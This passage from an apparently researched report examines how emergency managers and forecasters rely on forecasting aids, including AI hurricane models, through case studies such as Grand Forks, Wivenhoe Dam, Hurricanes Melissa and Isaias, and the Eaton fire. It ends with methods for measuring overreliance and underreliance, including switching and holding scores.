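Across these studies, people more often use a tool to confirm or document a plan than to change it. Managers in one reviewed paper reported that Risk Management Assistance had not changed their actions, though it had helped them confirm a plan or decide whether to send someone to check the ground.

Managers could truthfully say that a tool usually confirms what they already thought even if they used it perfectly, so this answer doesn't show that they rely on it too little. Suppose a commander and a tool favour the same plan on 90 of 100 fires. A commander who always followed the tool would change plans on only ten, and one who followed it in half of the disagreements would change plans on five. Either could give that answer in an interview. Only the ten disagreements show whether the commander relies on the tool too little, and most interviews don't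 separate them from the other fires.

Even then, a manager may have set the tool aside for good reasons or bad ones, or may never have consulted it before deciding.

| Explanation | Example | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance | A commander rejects a mapped control line for one closer to the fire, though mapped lines have held more often in similar weather. | Records of how often each kind of line has held |
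| Sound scepticism | The map rates a slope as too difficult to work on, but rain has fallen since morning and crews can reach it. | Weather readings that the commander had at the time |
| Record-keeping | The team agrees a plan at noon, and a specialist adds supporting maps to the file that evening. | The time of the decision and the time someone first opened the maps |

Some managers had little room to change their strategy in response to a map, even a better one. Officials told researchers that they felt pressure from the public and their own agencies to put fires out quickly. In places where fires tend to become long and dangerous, some said they would probably put out any fire while it was small.

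Culture also affects use. Some potential users believed that a good fire manager doesn't need the information these tools provide. This seems more like underreliance than scepticism, because the belief would count against an accurate tool as much as a poor one.

Seeing a plan confirmed can also make people too confident. The dashboard displays planning boundaries that local staff drew in workshops before the fire season, using their own knowledge as well as the program's maps. A local manager who checks a plan against those boundaries is partly checking it against the opinions of the same office, so agreement between the plan and the map is weaker evidence than it appears. The same is true of agreement between two AI models trained on the same data.

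Documentation still has value, since officials may have to defend a decision long after the fire. But a file completed afterwards can mislead a reviewer. It may contain a map that supports the decision without showing that people first looked at the map after the crews had left. An agency could easily prevent this by having the software record when each person first opened a forecast.

### Not confident enough to warn

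For floods, the closest equivalent is an Australian study, *Flash flooding case studies to improve predictions and the communication of uncertainty* (Mooney, Wilke and colleagues, 2026). It examined three floods through documents, informal interviews and workshops with the agencies involved. In Australia, the Bureau of Meteorology warns of heavy rain, while state emergency services and local councils have the main responsibility for flash flood warnings. The forecasts came from conventional weather models, but the agencies had to deal with a dangerous outcome that was possible though far from certain, as they would with an AI ensemble.

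Thunderstorms flooded parts of Adelaide early on 28 November 2023 and trapped cars during the morning rush hour. Forecasters had seen some sign of heavy rain in the days before, but the weather system was complex and came from an unusual direction. The State Emergency Service was not confident enough to warn the public beforehand. It also kept staff on call overnight instead of fully activating its response.

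Mooney and colleagues suggest that a more certain forecast could have led to full activation, but so could a lower action threshold. If calling staff in overnight costs $20,000 and would avoid $200,000 of damage in a flood, the cost-loss rule justifies calling them in at a 10% chance of flooding. "Not confident enough" could mean that the forecast chance was below a sensible threshold, in which case not fully activating would be a sound decision that turned out badly. It could also mean that the service had no threshold and waited for a level of confidence that flash flood forecasts rarely provide, which would be a form of underreliance.

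When forecasters choose the warning threshold, it can be too high for local conditions, as in Adelaide. The Bureau bases its warnings on how rare the predicted rainfall is. For heavy rain, the forecast must reach an amount that a place has a 10% chance of exceeding in any year. Parts of Adelaide flood in less rain than that, so a manager there who waits for the warning may act too late.

In Hobart in May 2018, the weather models gave little indication of how intense the rain would be or where it would fall. Forecasters initially thought flash flooding was less likely than damaging wind, and the storms caused more than $135 million in losses. Near Maitland, New South Wales, in July 2022, the models predicted heavy rain, but the predicted location varied by hundreds of kilometres along the coast. More than 5,000 people were cut off for up to 12 days. We can't tell from the damage alone whether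 an agency ignored a clear forecast or, as in Hobart, had much less to act on.

Workshop participants scored each part of the warning process from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The overall averages were 3.1 for the Maitland flood, 2.9 for Adelaide and 2.3 for Hobart. Weather observations scored highest every time, and impact forecasts scored lowest. A manager would expect this, since rain gauges can measure how much rain has fallen but nobody could reliably predict which streets would flood.

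The participants knew how each flood had ended and were partly scoring their own agencies. All three cases were floods that stakeholders considered notable. Without a comparable set of storms that caused no flood, the study can't show how many false alarms Adelaide would have had if the emergency service had warned more readily. Ensembles may help to estimate that in future, but Mooney and colleagues caution that current ones rarely capture the most extreme rain and that agencies can't yet put a comparable probability on how a city's drains and streets will respond to it.

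### What forecasters want from AI

Forecasters already compare several models every day when they encounter AI guidance. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each about one of two AI models. One model estimated the probability of severe hail, and the other the probability that a storm was of a particular type. The interviewers asked how forecasters choose which guidance to use. They also asked whether a model's technique, training data, past performance and developer mattered to forecasters, and whether it mattered that they could explore its output themselves.

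The forecasters decided gradually whether to trust a model, and Cains and colleagues recommend that developers involve them throughout the work. This suggests that even a good page of technical documentation will not win a forecaster's trust by itself.

In a survey at a 2021 forecasting experiment in NOAA's testbed, participants judged machine-learning products in much the same way as other guidance. Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) report the results in *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*. They were testing an idea that researchers had often assumed, that forecasters hesitate over machine learning because they can't see how it reaches its answers. The larger differences were between working forecasters, researchers and academics, who disagreed about what makes a new product successful. A developer who asks only other researchers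 may therefore build something that forecasters don't value.

People who attend a forecasting experiment are probably more open to new tools than their colleagues. Both studies also predate current AI weather models, which forecasters now see alongside conventional ones. The finding that trust takes time is more likely to still hold than any preference for a particular technique.

### What emergency managers want from AI

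Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, including cities, counties, states, charities and universities. Greenberg and Anderson report that the sessions produced 40 promising uses for AI. Participants most favoured predicting the effects of a disaster to support decisions, such as where to send resources first. Several also wanted AI to connect incoming reports with their emergency plans and flag when a trigger for action had been reached.

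When asked how they would choose a product, participants mentioned performance most often, followed by cost and then user support. The risk of error or misuse ranked 11th of 14. Greenberg and Anderson pose practical questions about performance, such as whether the product has worked in real emergencies or only in simulations, and whether the vendor is open about its shortcomings.

None of the 14 criteria concerns how a product should show its confidence. The reliability criterion covers whether an agency could carry on if the technology went down, but not whether a forecasting aid that is running normally has no forecast for one river. Managers may still care about how confidence is shown. The workshops covered every kind of AI, and participants' most common experience was with language models, used for tasks such as research, note taking and drafting plans. The managers at the Norman testbed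 had a lot to say about probabilities after a week of making decisions with them.

That experience may also explain some of their doubts. Many participants worried about the accuracy of current AI, and some feared that junior staff would miss errors in a language model's output. A river model tested against years of gauge readings has different faults from a chatbot, so managers' general distrust of "AI" may be stronger or weaker than a particular product warrants.

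Participants wanted people to check AI output before anyone acts on it. One jurisdiction already has an experienced planner verify a language model's findings about the jurisdiction's plans. Verifying a flood forecast in an office with one employee is harder, and instructions to verify made no difference in the flight experiments. An agency that requires these checks needs to decide who will check forecasts overnight and what they will check them against.

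Two other studies support parts of this account. Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, interviewed 32 professionals from different regions of the United States and identified 136 specific uses in seven categories. They report that commercial products are extremely costly and usually serve narrow purposes. The difference between their count and Aspen Digital's 40 probably reflects how finely each team divided the answers more than what managers wanted. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study based on workshops with US emergency managers, found most of them cautious. They worried about hidden reasoning and overreliance, and insisted that AI should supplement human judgment when lives are at stake.

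Aspen Digital's project exists to promote responsible adoption of AI, so its workshops may have attracted people who already saw a use for it. Even so, its results suggest that forecasters and emergency managers come to trust a model in different ways. A forecaster can watch a new model through hundreds of ordinary days and learn how it usually behaves, but a county director may need a flood model twice in ten years and has to rely on a published record or on someone who knows the model well.

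### What people can't report about themselves

Interviews help find problems that accuracy scores and developers' tests can miss. For example, fire managers told researchers that evacuation estimates had ignored conditions that limited access to certain roads.

Surveys and interviews are weak evidence about whether a tool improved a decision. None of the 27 papers in the fire review directly measured this. Rapp and colleagues define a good decision as one that fits the decision maker's own stated priorities, and they cite earlier research showing that people can become more confident without making better decisions. Nearly all users of one program for planning recovery after fires said it had helped them make better-informed decisions, but they had no way of knowing what they would have decided without it.

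Omission errors are especially hard to find through surveys and interviews. A duty officer who missed a rising river because the dashboard stayed green may never learn that an upstream gauge had shown it. In an interview a year later, the officer might sincerely describe a quiet night and reliable software. Even when people did notice something, they can misremember it, as with the pilots who "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared.

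People may also have reasons to describe their decisions in a certain way. In several of the fire studies, users stressed that they make the decisions, not the tools. That may be accurate, but a professional with legal responsibility for the outcome would be expected to say so even after following the map without much thought. Interviews therefore can't measure how often people in an agency rely on the tools too much or too little, and neither can the percentage who say they trust the software.

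### Who should interpret the uncertainty?

Many officials want an expert to interpret the forecast for them. An incident commander told Beeton and colleagues that without a specialist in the dashboard "the dots are probably not going to get connected", because most people on incident teams have day jobs that don't involve such tools. Most survey respondents recommended paying for more qualified analysts. In Australia, emergency services highly valued the Bureau's briefings, although the language could be inconsistent. Managers at the Norman testbed also wanted the forecaster's comments.

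An expert can add information that the display leaves out. A fire behavior analyst who saw yesterday's fire spread faster than the map predicted can warn the commander that today's map probably underestimates the speed too, something few commanders could work out from a probability.

The argument for letting managers interpret the uncertainty themselves is that only they know the consequences of each mistake. A forecaster who reports a 15% chance as "flooding is unlikely" has chosen one threshold for every user, as the Bureau did with its rainfall thresholds in Adelaide.

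Much of the disagreement disappears if the forecaster and the manager handle different parts of the uncertainty. The forecaster can better judge the hazard and the model, so should correct the probability when there is reason to and explain the correction. The manager, who can better judge the consequences, should then compare the corrected probability with the local threshold. Mooney and colleagues recommend something similar. They want agencies to establish in advance which rainfall or water level matters for each action, and how much certainty and notice the action requires. They also list those thresholds as a topic for further research, which suggests that many agencies don't yet have them.

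Forecasting and deciding are harder to separate in practice. A forecaster who knows that the county will evacuate at 20% may hesitate to raise the probability from 18% to 22%, so the manager's decision influences the forecast. Managers may also trust the person interpreting a forecast for the wrong reasons. Fire officials trusted model results more when they knew the specialist who had produced them, and were more sceptical of Risk Management Assistance staff they saw as outsiders. A familiar analyst may well understand the local ground better, but familiarity can also make a bad forecast more convincing.

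One-person offices using a service such as Flood Hub face the greatest difficulty, because they may have nobody to ask about a forecast. Hiring an analyst for each office would be unrealistic, but neighbouring counties might share one, or a national centre could answer calls at any hour, as England's Flood Forecasting Centre does. None of these studies compared the decisions of managers who had an interpreter with those of managers who had only the numbers, so it remains uncertain how much such a service would help.

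When an expert interprets the forecast, the agency should record the original probability, the expert's correction and the manager's threshold separately. If the decision goes wrong, a reviewer can then tell whether the model was wrong, the expert made the forecast worse, or the manager waited for more certainty than the decision required.

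## What real incidents show

Dated forecasts, orders and court evidence from real emergencies help show what people knew at the time, which interviewees may misremember. Two older floods, neither involving AI, concern opposite mistakes in using forecasts. In Grand Forks, North Dakota, officials trusted one number too much. Lawyers argued for years over whether engineers at Wivenhoe Dam in Queensland had given too little weight to a rain forecast.

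### Forty-nine feet at Grand Forks

In February 1997, after a winter of heavy snow, the National Weather Service forecast that the Red River at Grand Forks would crest that spring at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if the usual amount fell. It gave no margin of error for either figure. *Who Decides?* (Pielke, 1999) found that some people took 49 feet as the exact level to expect and others as the highest the river could go. Giving two figures probably encouraged the second reading, because they look like the ends of a range. But the 49-foot figure assumed only average rain and snow, so the river could rise higher if more fell.

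The city raised its levees two or three feet above the forecast crest, which stayed at 49 feet until the middle of April. Forecasters then raised the forecast several times within a few days, too late for crews to build much higher. The river went over the levees and crested at about 54 feet, and most of the city's roughly 50,000 residents had to leave. Part of the error came from converting the river's flow into a height. Forecasters had to extend their conversion curve beyond the flows measured there, which made the forecast least reliable for floods as large as this one.

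Nate Silver, in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), calculates that past forecast errors implied a margin of about nine feet either way, which gave levees built for 51 feet about a 35% chance of failing to hold the river. He also reports that the forecasters left out the margin because they feared the public would lose confidence in them. The 35% is rough because few earlier floods had been that large, but even half that chance would easily have justified moving hospital records or family belongings out of basements. Federal flood insurance generally takes 30 days to come into force, so a resident told in early March of a one-in-three chance could still have bought it in time. It is much less certain that the city could have built levees four feet higher.

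### Rain that had not yet fallen at Wivenhoe

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water and keeps empty space above it to hold floods. During heavy rain in January 2011, its engineers had to decide how fast to release water. Early releases keep space free, but they cut off low bridges and can add to flooding downstream. If engineers hold water back and the rain continues, they may later have to release much more at once to protect the dam.

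The Bureau of Meteorology gave the engineers 24-hour rainfall forecasts for the catchment. The engineers calculated the future lake level with and without that rain, which gave them some idea of how much the level depended on rain still to come. They based their releases mainly on the rain that had already fallen. For the first few days they kept the flow low enough to spare most homes in the city, then increased it sharply on 11 January as the lake rose towards a level that threatened the dam. The Brisbane River flooded thousands of properties and peaked in the city on 13 January.

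Property owners brought a class action in the Supreme Court of New South Wales, and in November 2019 Justice Robert Beech-Jones found the engineers negligent. He held that the dam's operating manual required them to take forecast rain into account and that they should have released more water earlier. Seqwater, the dam's owner, appealed. In September 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned the finding against it, holding that the claimants had not proved that the engineers fell short of the standard expected of professionals in their position. The appeal ruling did not establish that the rain forecasts were too poor to use.

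A calculation that counts only fallen rain treats the chance of more rain as zero. Suppose an early release would cost $20 million in closed bridges and flooded farms, but would avoid $400 million of damage in the city if another big storm came. The cost-loss rule favours releasing water if the chance of that storm is above 5%, so even a quite unreliable forecast can justify a release. However, if the forecast rain misses the catchment, the engineers will have needlessly flooded people whom their manual also required them to protect. The real costs were in dispute, and a 24-hour rainfall total without a probability gave the engineers no direct way to apply the rule. A convenient single assumption took the place of a range in both incidents, a 49-foot river in Grand Forks and no more rain at Wivenhoe.

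### Hurricane Melissa, six hours at a time

The National Hurricane Center normally publishes a written discussion explaining its forecast every six hours. Its discussions of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, record what the AI model predicted and how much weight forecasters gave it before anyone knew the outcome.

On the afternoon of Thursday 23 October, Melissa was a lopsided tropical storm with winds of 40 knots, but it became a major hurricane (Category 3 or above) in all 50 members of Google DeepMind's ensemble forecast, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025). The table covers the forecasts from that discussion to the center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 22* (2025), three days later.

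| Eastern time | Winds at the time | DeepMind's 50 members | Highest winds in the official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 23 October, 5 p.m. | 40 knots | All reach Category 3 or above | 125 knots |
| Friday 24 October, 5 p.m. | 55 knots | A majority reach Category 5 | 135 knots |
| Saturday 25 October, 5 a.m. | 60 knots | 41 are at Category 4 or 5 on Monday afternoon | 135 knots |
| Saturday 25 October, 11 a.m. | 60 knots | About 40 reach Category 5 | 135 knots |
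| Saturday 25 October, 5 p.m. | 80 knots | About 40 reach Category 5 | 140 knots |
| Sunday 26 October, 5 p.m. | 125 knots | 48 reach Category 5 | 140 knots |

Category 5 begins at 137 knots and the Center forecasts winds in steps of five knots, so a peak of 135 knots is the highest forecast that still counts as Category 4.

The forecasters used their own judgment alongside the AI. Lowry's *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend* reported at the time that Wednesday's official forecast was already more aggressive than the average of DeepMind's members. The Center also discounted the American GFS, a physics-based model, as an outlier because it kept predicting that the storm would turn out to sea. The GFS's five-day track forecasts were wrong by an average of 500 miles, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025).

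On Saturday morning Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, reported that roughly 40 of the 50 ensemble members had Melissa reaching Category 5, much as in earlier runs. But he kept the official peak forecast at 135 knots because he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty" (National Hurricane Center, *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17*, 2025).

### Why 40 out of 50 is not an 80% chance

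Melissa was barely moving, and the models' forecasts differed on where it would drift over the next day and a half. The two main AI models forecast a track west or slightly south of west, over very warm open water. The traditional models forecast a west-northwest track towards Jamaica, whose mountains could weaken the storm. If most of DeepMind's ensemble members shared the more southerly track, many of them would have reached Category 5 for the same reason, and all of those would have been too strong if that track was wrong.

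Melissa's track was uncertain. To use invented figures, suppose the southerly track had a 70% chance of being right, and Melissa had an 80% chance of reaching Category 5 on that track and a 20% chance on the other. The overall chance of a Category 5 would be 62%, even with 40 of 50 ensemble members showing one.

Forecasters could judge how reliable a count of 40 was only from past storms, and on that Saturday they had almost none to use. The model was in its first season at the Center, and Category 5 hurricanes are so rare that the three in 2025 were the second-highest season total on record. Melissa's outcome adds very little evidence because it is a single case.

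The meaning of a member count also depends on which event is counted. Six hours before Papin's discussion, a colleague reported in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 16* (2025) that 41 members had the storm at Category 4 or 5 on Monday afternoon. That number is close to the 40 members reaching Category 5, but it includes weaker storms and applies to a fixed hour, while the count of 40 includes only storms that reached Category 5, at any hour. Neither count gives the chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica, which an official on the island would want to know.

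The ensemble average can also peak below most of the members, because they peak at different times. For example, one member might peak at 150 knots on Monday morning while another is at 120, and the second might peak at 150 that evening after the first has dropped to 120. Both reach Category 5, but their average never rises above 135 knots, which is below Category 5. The official forecast on Saturday morning was closest to the DeepMind average, so Papin could forecast a peak below Category 5 without rejecting the ensemble's results.

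### What changed by Saturday evening

By 5 p.m. the share of members reaching Category 5 was still about four fifths, but Papin raised the official peak to 140 knots. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) gives his reasons. Rapid strengthening seemed to have begun, and a physics-based hurricane model now also peaked at Category 5. The storm had started moving west, and the track forecasts agreed more closely. Papin wrote that there was little to prevent further strengthening as long as Melissa stayed far enough south of Jamaica. The uncertainty that the count of members left out had shrunk, so the same count deserved more weight.

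Hurricane Melissa's winds increased by 50 knots in the 24 hours to the morning of Sunday 26 October (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20*, 2025). The hurricane came ashore near New Hope, in southwestern Jamaica, on Tuesday 28 October with estimated winds of 160 knots, or 185 mph (National Hurricane Center, *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update*, 2025). Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives preliminary figures of 45 deaths in Jamaica and 93 across the Caribbean, with $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica.

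An earlier Category 5 forecast would probably not have changed much for most people in Jamaica. The message on Thursday was already to rush preparations to completion, and on Saturday morning it was to finish them that day. Papin also stressed that Category 4 and Category 5 landfalls would differ very little in their overall effects. The six-hour delay would matter most to someone with a decision near the boundary between the two categories, such as the manager of a shelter built to withstand 155 mph winds. That manager should have been planning for stronger winds since Friday evening, when the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025) called Category 5 a "distinct possibility".

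The wording could have misled the manager, though. On Saturday morning the discussion called Category 5 only "a possibility", although 40 of 50 ensemble members (80%) predicted it. On the World Meteorological Organization's scale, "possible" means a probability of no more than 44%.

Anyone who treated the official peak as the highest possible wind speed would have repeated the mistake made at Grand Forks. Melissa's winds at landfall were 25 knots above the peak in Saturday morning's forecast and 20 knots above the peak in that evening's. Cangialosi and colleagues say the Center gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Saturday evening's forecast, issued 68 hours before landfall, fits that timing, but it placed the 140-knot peak out at sea and predicted that winds would drop to 130 knots, Category 4, as the storm neared the coast. It was still an exceptionally good forecast,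 given that Melissa was only a Category 1 storm at the time.

Later accounts turned the share of members into a probability. daily.dev's *AI breakthrough*, a summary of the model's performance, says the model predicted the jump to Category 5 with "80% confidence" five days out and close to 100% three days out. The Center's discussions report about 40 of 50 members reaching Category 5 three days before landfall and 48 two days before. For five days out, they give the number reaching Category 3 or above instead. The two accounts may use different runs or count back from different moments. Either way, an official who read the summary might expect the model to be right four times in five about storms like this, though nobody has shown that it is.

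According to the same summary, the early warning led to effective evacuations in Jamaica. The Center's discussions can't confirm this because they record forecasters' decisions, not what Jamaican officials did next.

### Hurricane Isaias and the eastern track

A year later, forecasters routinely used AI guidance, and its effect on local decisions is easier to trace. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, conventional models projected that Isaias would move towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model projected a track to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Forecasters therefore saw the uncertainty mainly as a split between two groups of models.

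EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) describes the decision the Center made at 11 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 7 October. The Center moved its official track east, though not as far as DeepMind's average, and issued watches for wind and storm surge, citing the forecasts on the eastern side, which showed a stronger and faster storm. The forecasters had to draw one track, but they did not limit the watches to what that track implied. They acted on a more dangerous possibility that they did not yet consider the most likely, as the cost-loss rule recommends when issuing a watch does little harm compared with being caught unprepared.

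The Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias* (2026) reported that the county, which includes Destin, declared a state of emergency from 5 p.m. that day. Early on Thursday the models were still split. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), the official track still relied on DeepMind's average and on a consensus that corrects several models for their past errors, because these had been the most accurate that year. WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026) reported that by early Friday officials had ordered evacuations for much of the area around Navarre Beach, where some residents were leaving and others had decided to stay. Isaias came ashore near Destin at about 9:30 that evening with winds of 105 mph.

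The ensembles of the European and American physics-based models put Isaias's landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model had the time right to within a few hours. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes these results, which come from the weather technology company HurriLab, as preliminary. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the introduction of AI models at the Hurricane Center, so he has some stake in their success. But the place and time of landfall are known, which leaves little room for a favourable interpretation.

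The timing error could have been more dangerous than the location error. A coastal county that needed 30 hours to evacuate and planned for landfall late on Saturday evening would have started on Friday afternoon, about six hours before the hurricane arrived. A county that believed the western track might not have evacuated at all.

There is good evidence that DeepMind's forecasts influenced the official track, and the watches followed from forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance. The evidence that these influenced the counties' decisions is mostly timing. Okaloosa's declaration came a few hours after the watches, but its officials may also have been looking at the model tracks or at what neighbouring counties were doing. This evidence is not enough to conclude that AI caused the evacuations.

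DeepMind predicted the storm's track best, but Michael Brennan, the Center's director, told Meszaros that the Center's blended forecast predicted its strength better. A manager choosing which streets to evacuate for storm surge needs to know both the track and the strength.

### The Eaton fire and the missing map

The Eaton fire began at about 6:20 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the hills above Altadena, California. The National Weather Service had clearly warned of a life-threatening windstorm and had used its rare "particularly dangerous situation" label. The label conveyed how dangerous any fire would be, but not which neighbourhoods it would reach or when.

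Officials ordered the eastern side of Altadena to evacuate that evening. The order for neighbourhoods west of Lake Avenue came around 3:25 a.m., hours after fire had been reported there. The fire killed 19 people, nearly all of them west of Lake Avenue, and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. The McChrystal Group's official review for Los Angeles County found that around midnight, fire staff had suggested evacuating foothill areas further west.

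The review's main findings concern outdated policies, unclear responsibilities, too few staff and trouble sharing information. They don't identify which spread predictions, if any, reached the commanders, or when. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the commanders ignored a map that showed fire in west Altadena, trusted one that didn't, or worked without a map. Ignoring the first map would suggest underreliance, and trusting the second might suggest overreliance. If they had no map, the incident would provide no evidence about how people use forecasts.

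Even a prompt map might not have helped. Standard fuel maps class built-up land as unable to burn, so a conventional simulation can show a fire stopping at the edge of a town when embers would really carry it from house to house. A commander who assumed the uncoloured streets were safe would have made the same mistake as a flood manager who takes a missing forecast for a forecast of no flood. A trigger point might have helped more. Commanders could have agreed in advance to clear the western neighbourhoods once the fire crossed a certain canyon, or once strong winds had kept aircraft from mapping its edge for an hour, and they would not have needed a prediction. However, such triggers are easier to choose now that we know which streets burned.

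### What case reports leave out

Hindsight affects both the writers and readers of these accounts, much as it affected the county managers in the questionnaire. The forecast discussions for Melissa are better evidence than most because forecasters wrote them before the outcome was known and included guidance they considered but did not follow.

Choosing cases because they ended in disaster creates a more serious bias. Suppose a warehouse owner should clear the stock only when the chance of a flood is above 50%. The owner receives 100 well-calibrated forecasts of a 20% chance and leaves the stock in place every time. About 20 floods follow and cost $8 million, while clearing the warehouse every time would have cost $20 million. An inquiry that looked only at the 20 floods would find that the owner ignored a warning before each one, but would miss the $12 million saved overall.

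With AI models, by contrast, the successes attract the attention. Melissa and Isaias became famous partly because DeepMind's model did well on them. Cangialosi and colleagues note that Hurricane Center forecasts also had large errors in 2025 for Jerry, a storm that did not strengthen as predicted. Few people outside the field will have heard of it. The television station KION reported that Hogsett, then still at the Center, and a Google DeepMind representative both cautioned against judging the model by a single storm. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett also said that traditional models had done better on some other storms that year. Scores for whole seasons are a better guide to which model to trust.

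Forecasts that people ignored are the hardest to find. The Center's forecasters must explain their choices in public several times a day, but a county director who opens a flood map, doubts it and closes the page leaves no record unless the software logs the visit. If the river then stays low, nobody will ask the director why the map was ignored.

Good decisions can also go unrecorded. When a town rightly puts up its barrier at a 20% chance of flooding, the river usually stays low, and the town is left with an overtime bill and perhaps a complaint at the next council meeting. No inquiry follows, so the next official who gets a 20% forecast can find plenty written about towns that waited and were flooded, but almost nothing about towns that acted in time.

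## How to measure overreliance and underreliance

Inquiries are held after disasters, so an agency can't learn from them alone whether its staff rely on a forecasting aid too much or too little. It has to collect its own evidence, from exercises in which it controls what the aid shows and from a log of real incidents. It also has to decide what to count, and the easiest measures are misleading.

### What trust ratings and agreement rates miss

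Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a manager may distrust a flood model and still follow it because nothing better is available. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so people's answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence also reported relying on the system less. An agency that retrains managers because they give low trust ratings might therefore be retraining those who compare the forecast with gauge readings.

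Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. Both groups rated their trust in the AI at about 4.4 out of 7. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people who saw the highlighting switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, and the others 30% of the time. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

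Agreement rates can overstate reliance, because a manager who would have closed the road anyway agrees with the aid without relying on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answers after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or to change their answers.

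The accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 of the experiments reported, isn't enough to measure reliance either. If managers are right 65% of the time and the aid 70%, managers who copy the aid without thinking will gain five percentage points of accuracy. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) treats how much people rely on an aid separately from how good their decisions are.

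In two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of decisions that used the advice appropriately by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no measurable change. The improvement is therefore not evidence that people got better at spotting bad advice.

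### Two scores from two answers

Schemmer and colleagues ask each person to decide before and after seeing the advice. They exclude every case in which the first answer matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the person then followed the aid or their own judgment. The remaining cases give two scores, each between 0 and 1.

- Relative AI reliance, or the switching score, covers decisions where the person began wrong and the aid was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right advice. A low score indicates underreliance.
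- Relative self-reliance, or the holding score, covers decisions where the person began right and the aid was wrong. It is the share in which the person held to the right answer. A low score indicates overreliance.

Suppose 20 managers take part in an exercise with ten injects, and for each one they decide whether to close a low-lying road. The aid is right on seven injects and wrong on three, so the managers make 140 decisions with correct advice and 60 with wrong advice.

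| First answer | Aid right (140 decisions) | Aid wrong (60 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90, all of which stayed right | 40, of which 26 held and 14 switched to the wrong advice |
| Wrong | 50, of which 30 switched to the right advice and 20 didn't | 20, all of which stayed wrong |
| Score | Switching: 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60 | Holding: 26 ÷ 40 = 0.65 |

Simpler counts from the same exercise could overstate how much the managers relied on the aid. Their final decisions matched the aid in 154 of 200 cases (77%), but in 110 of those cases the manager had already chosen the same answer before seeing the aid. Another common method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every wrong decision made with wrong advice as overreliance. By that count the managers overrelied in 34 of 60 cases, although in 20 of the 34 they were wrong before they saw any advice.

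The managers' accuracy rose from 65% to 73%, slightly above the aid's 70%. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person using an aid does better than either the person or the aid alone, so these managers meet that definition. An agency that measured only accuracy would not learn that its staff had rejected good advice 20 times and accepted bad advice 14 times.

The two scores are most informative when added together. A manager who followed the aid at random in 60% of disagreements would have a switching score of about 0.6 and a holding score of about 0.4. Following it at random in 10% of disagreements would give about 0.1 and 0.9. Both totals are about 1, so only a total above 1 suggests that people can tell good advice from bad. The 20 managers' scores add up to 1.25.

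Some published results look weaker by this test. In the hotel experiment, people who saw no highlighting rejected wrong advice 72% of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they could recognise it. But they also rejected correct advice 70% of the time when their own answer was wrong. Their two scores total 1.01, about what they would have scored by ignoring the AI at random. With the highlighting, the total was 1.08. The people whom Chen and colleagues asked about diabetes meals scored 0.42 and 0.54, a total of 0.95. The test is rough because the questions people get wrong at first may differ from the ones they get right.

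An agency should always look at both the switching score and the holding score. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples were associated with a higher switching score and a lower holding score. A supplier who reported only the switching score could present the higher score as a success, although people may simply have followed the AI more often.

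Setting aside the cases of agreement may also hide some overreliance. In 20 decisions in the road exercise, the manager and the aid gave the same wrong answer. Some of those managers might have checked further and corrected themselves if the aid hadn't confirmed their first answer. Researchers can measure this effect, which the two scores miss, by adding a comparison group that works without the aid.

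### Three wrong forecasts, however many managers

The holding score of 0.65 comes from 40 decisions but only three wrong forecasts, so it depends heavily on which mistakes the designer chose. Suppose one forecast used rainfall data that was plainly out of date, and managers held out against it in 13 of 14 cases. They held out against the second in 11 of 13 cases. The third was only slightly too low, and they held out against it in just 2 of 13. Without the third forecast, the score would have been 0.89.

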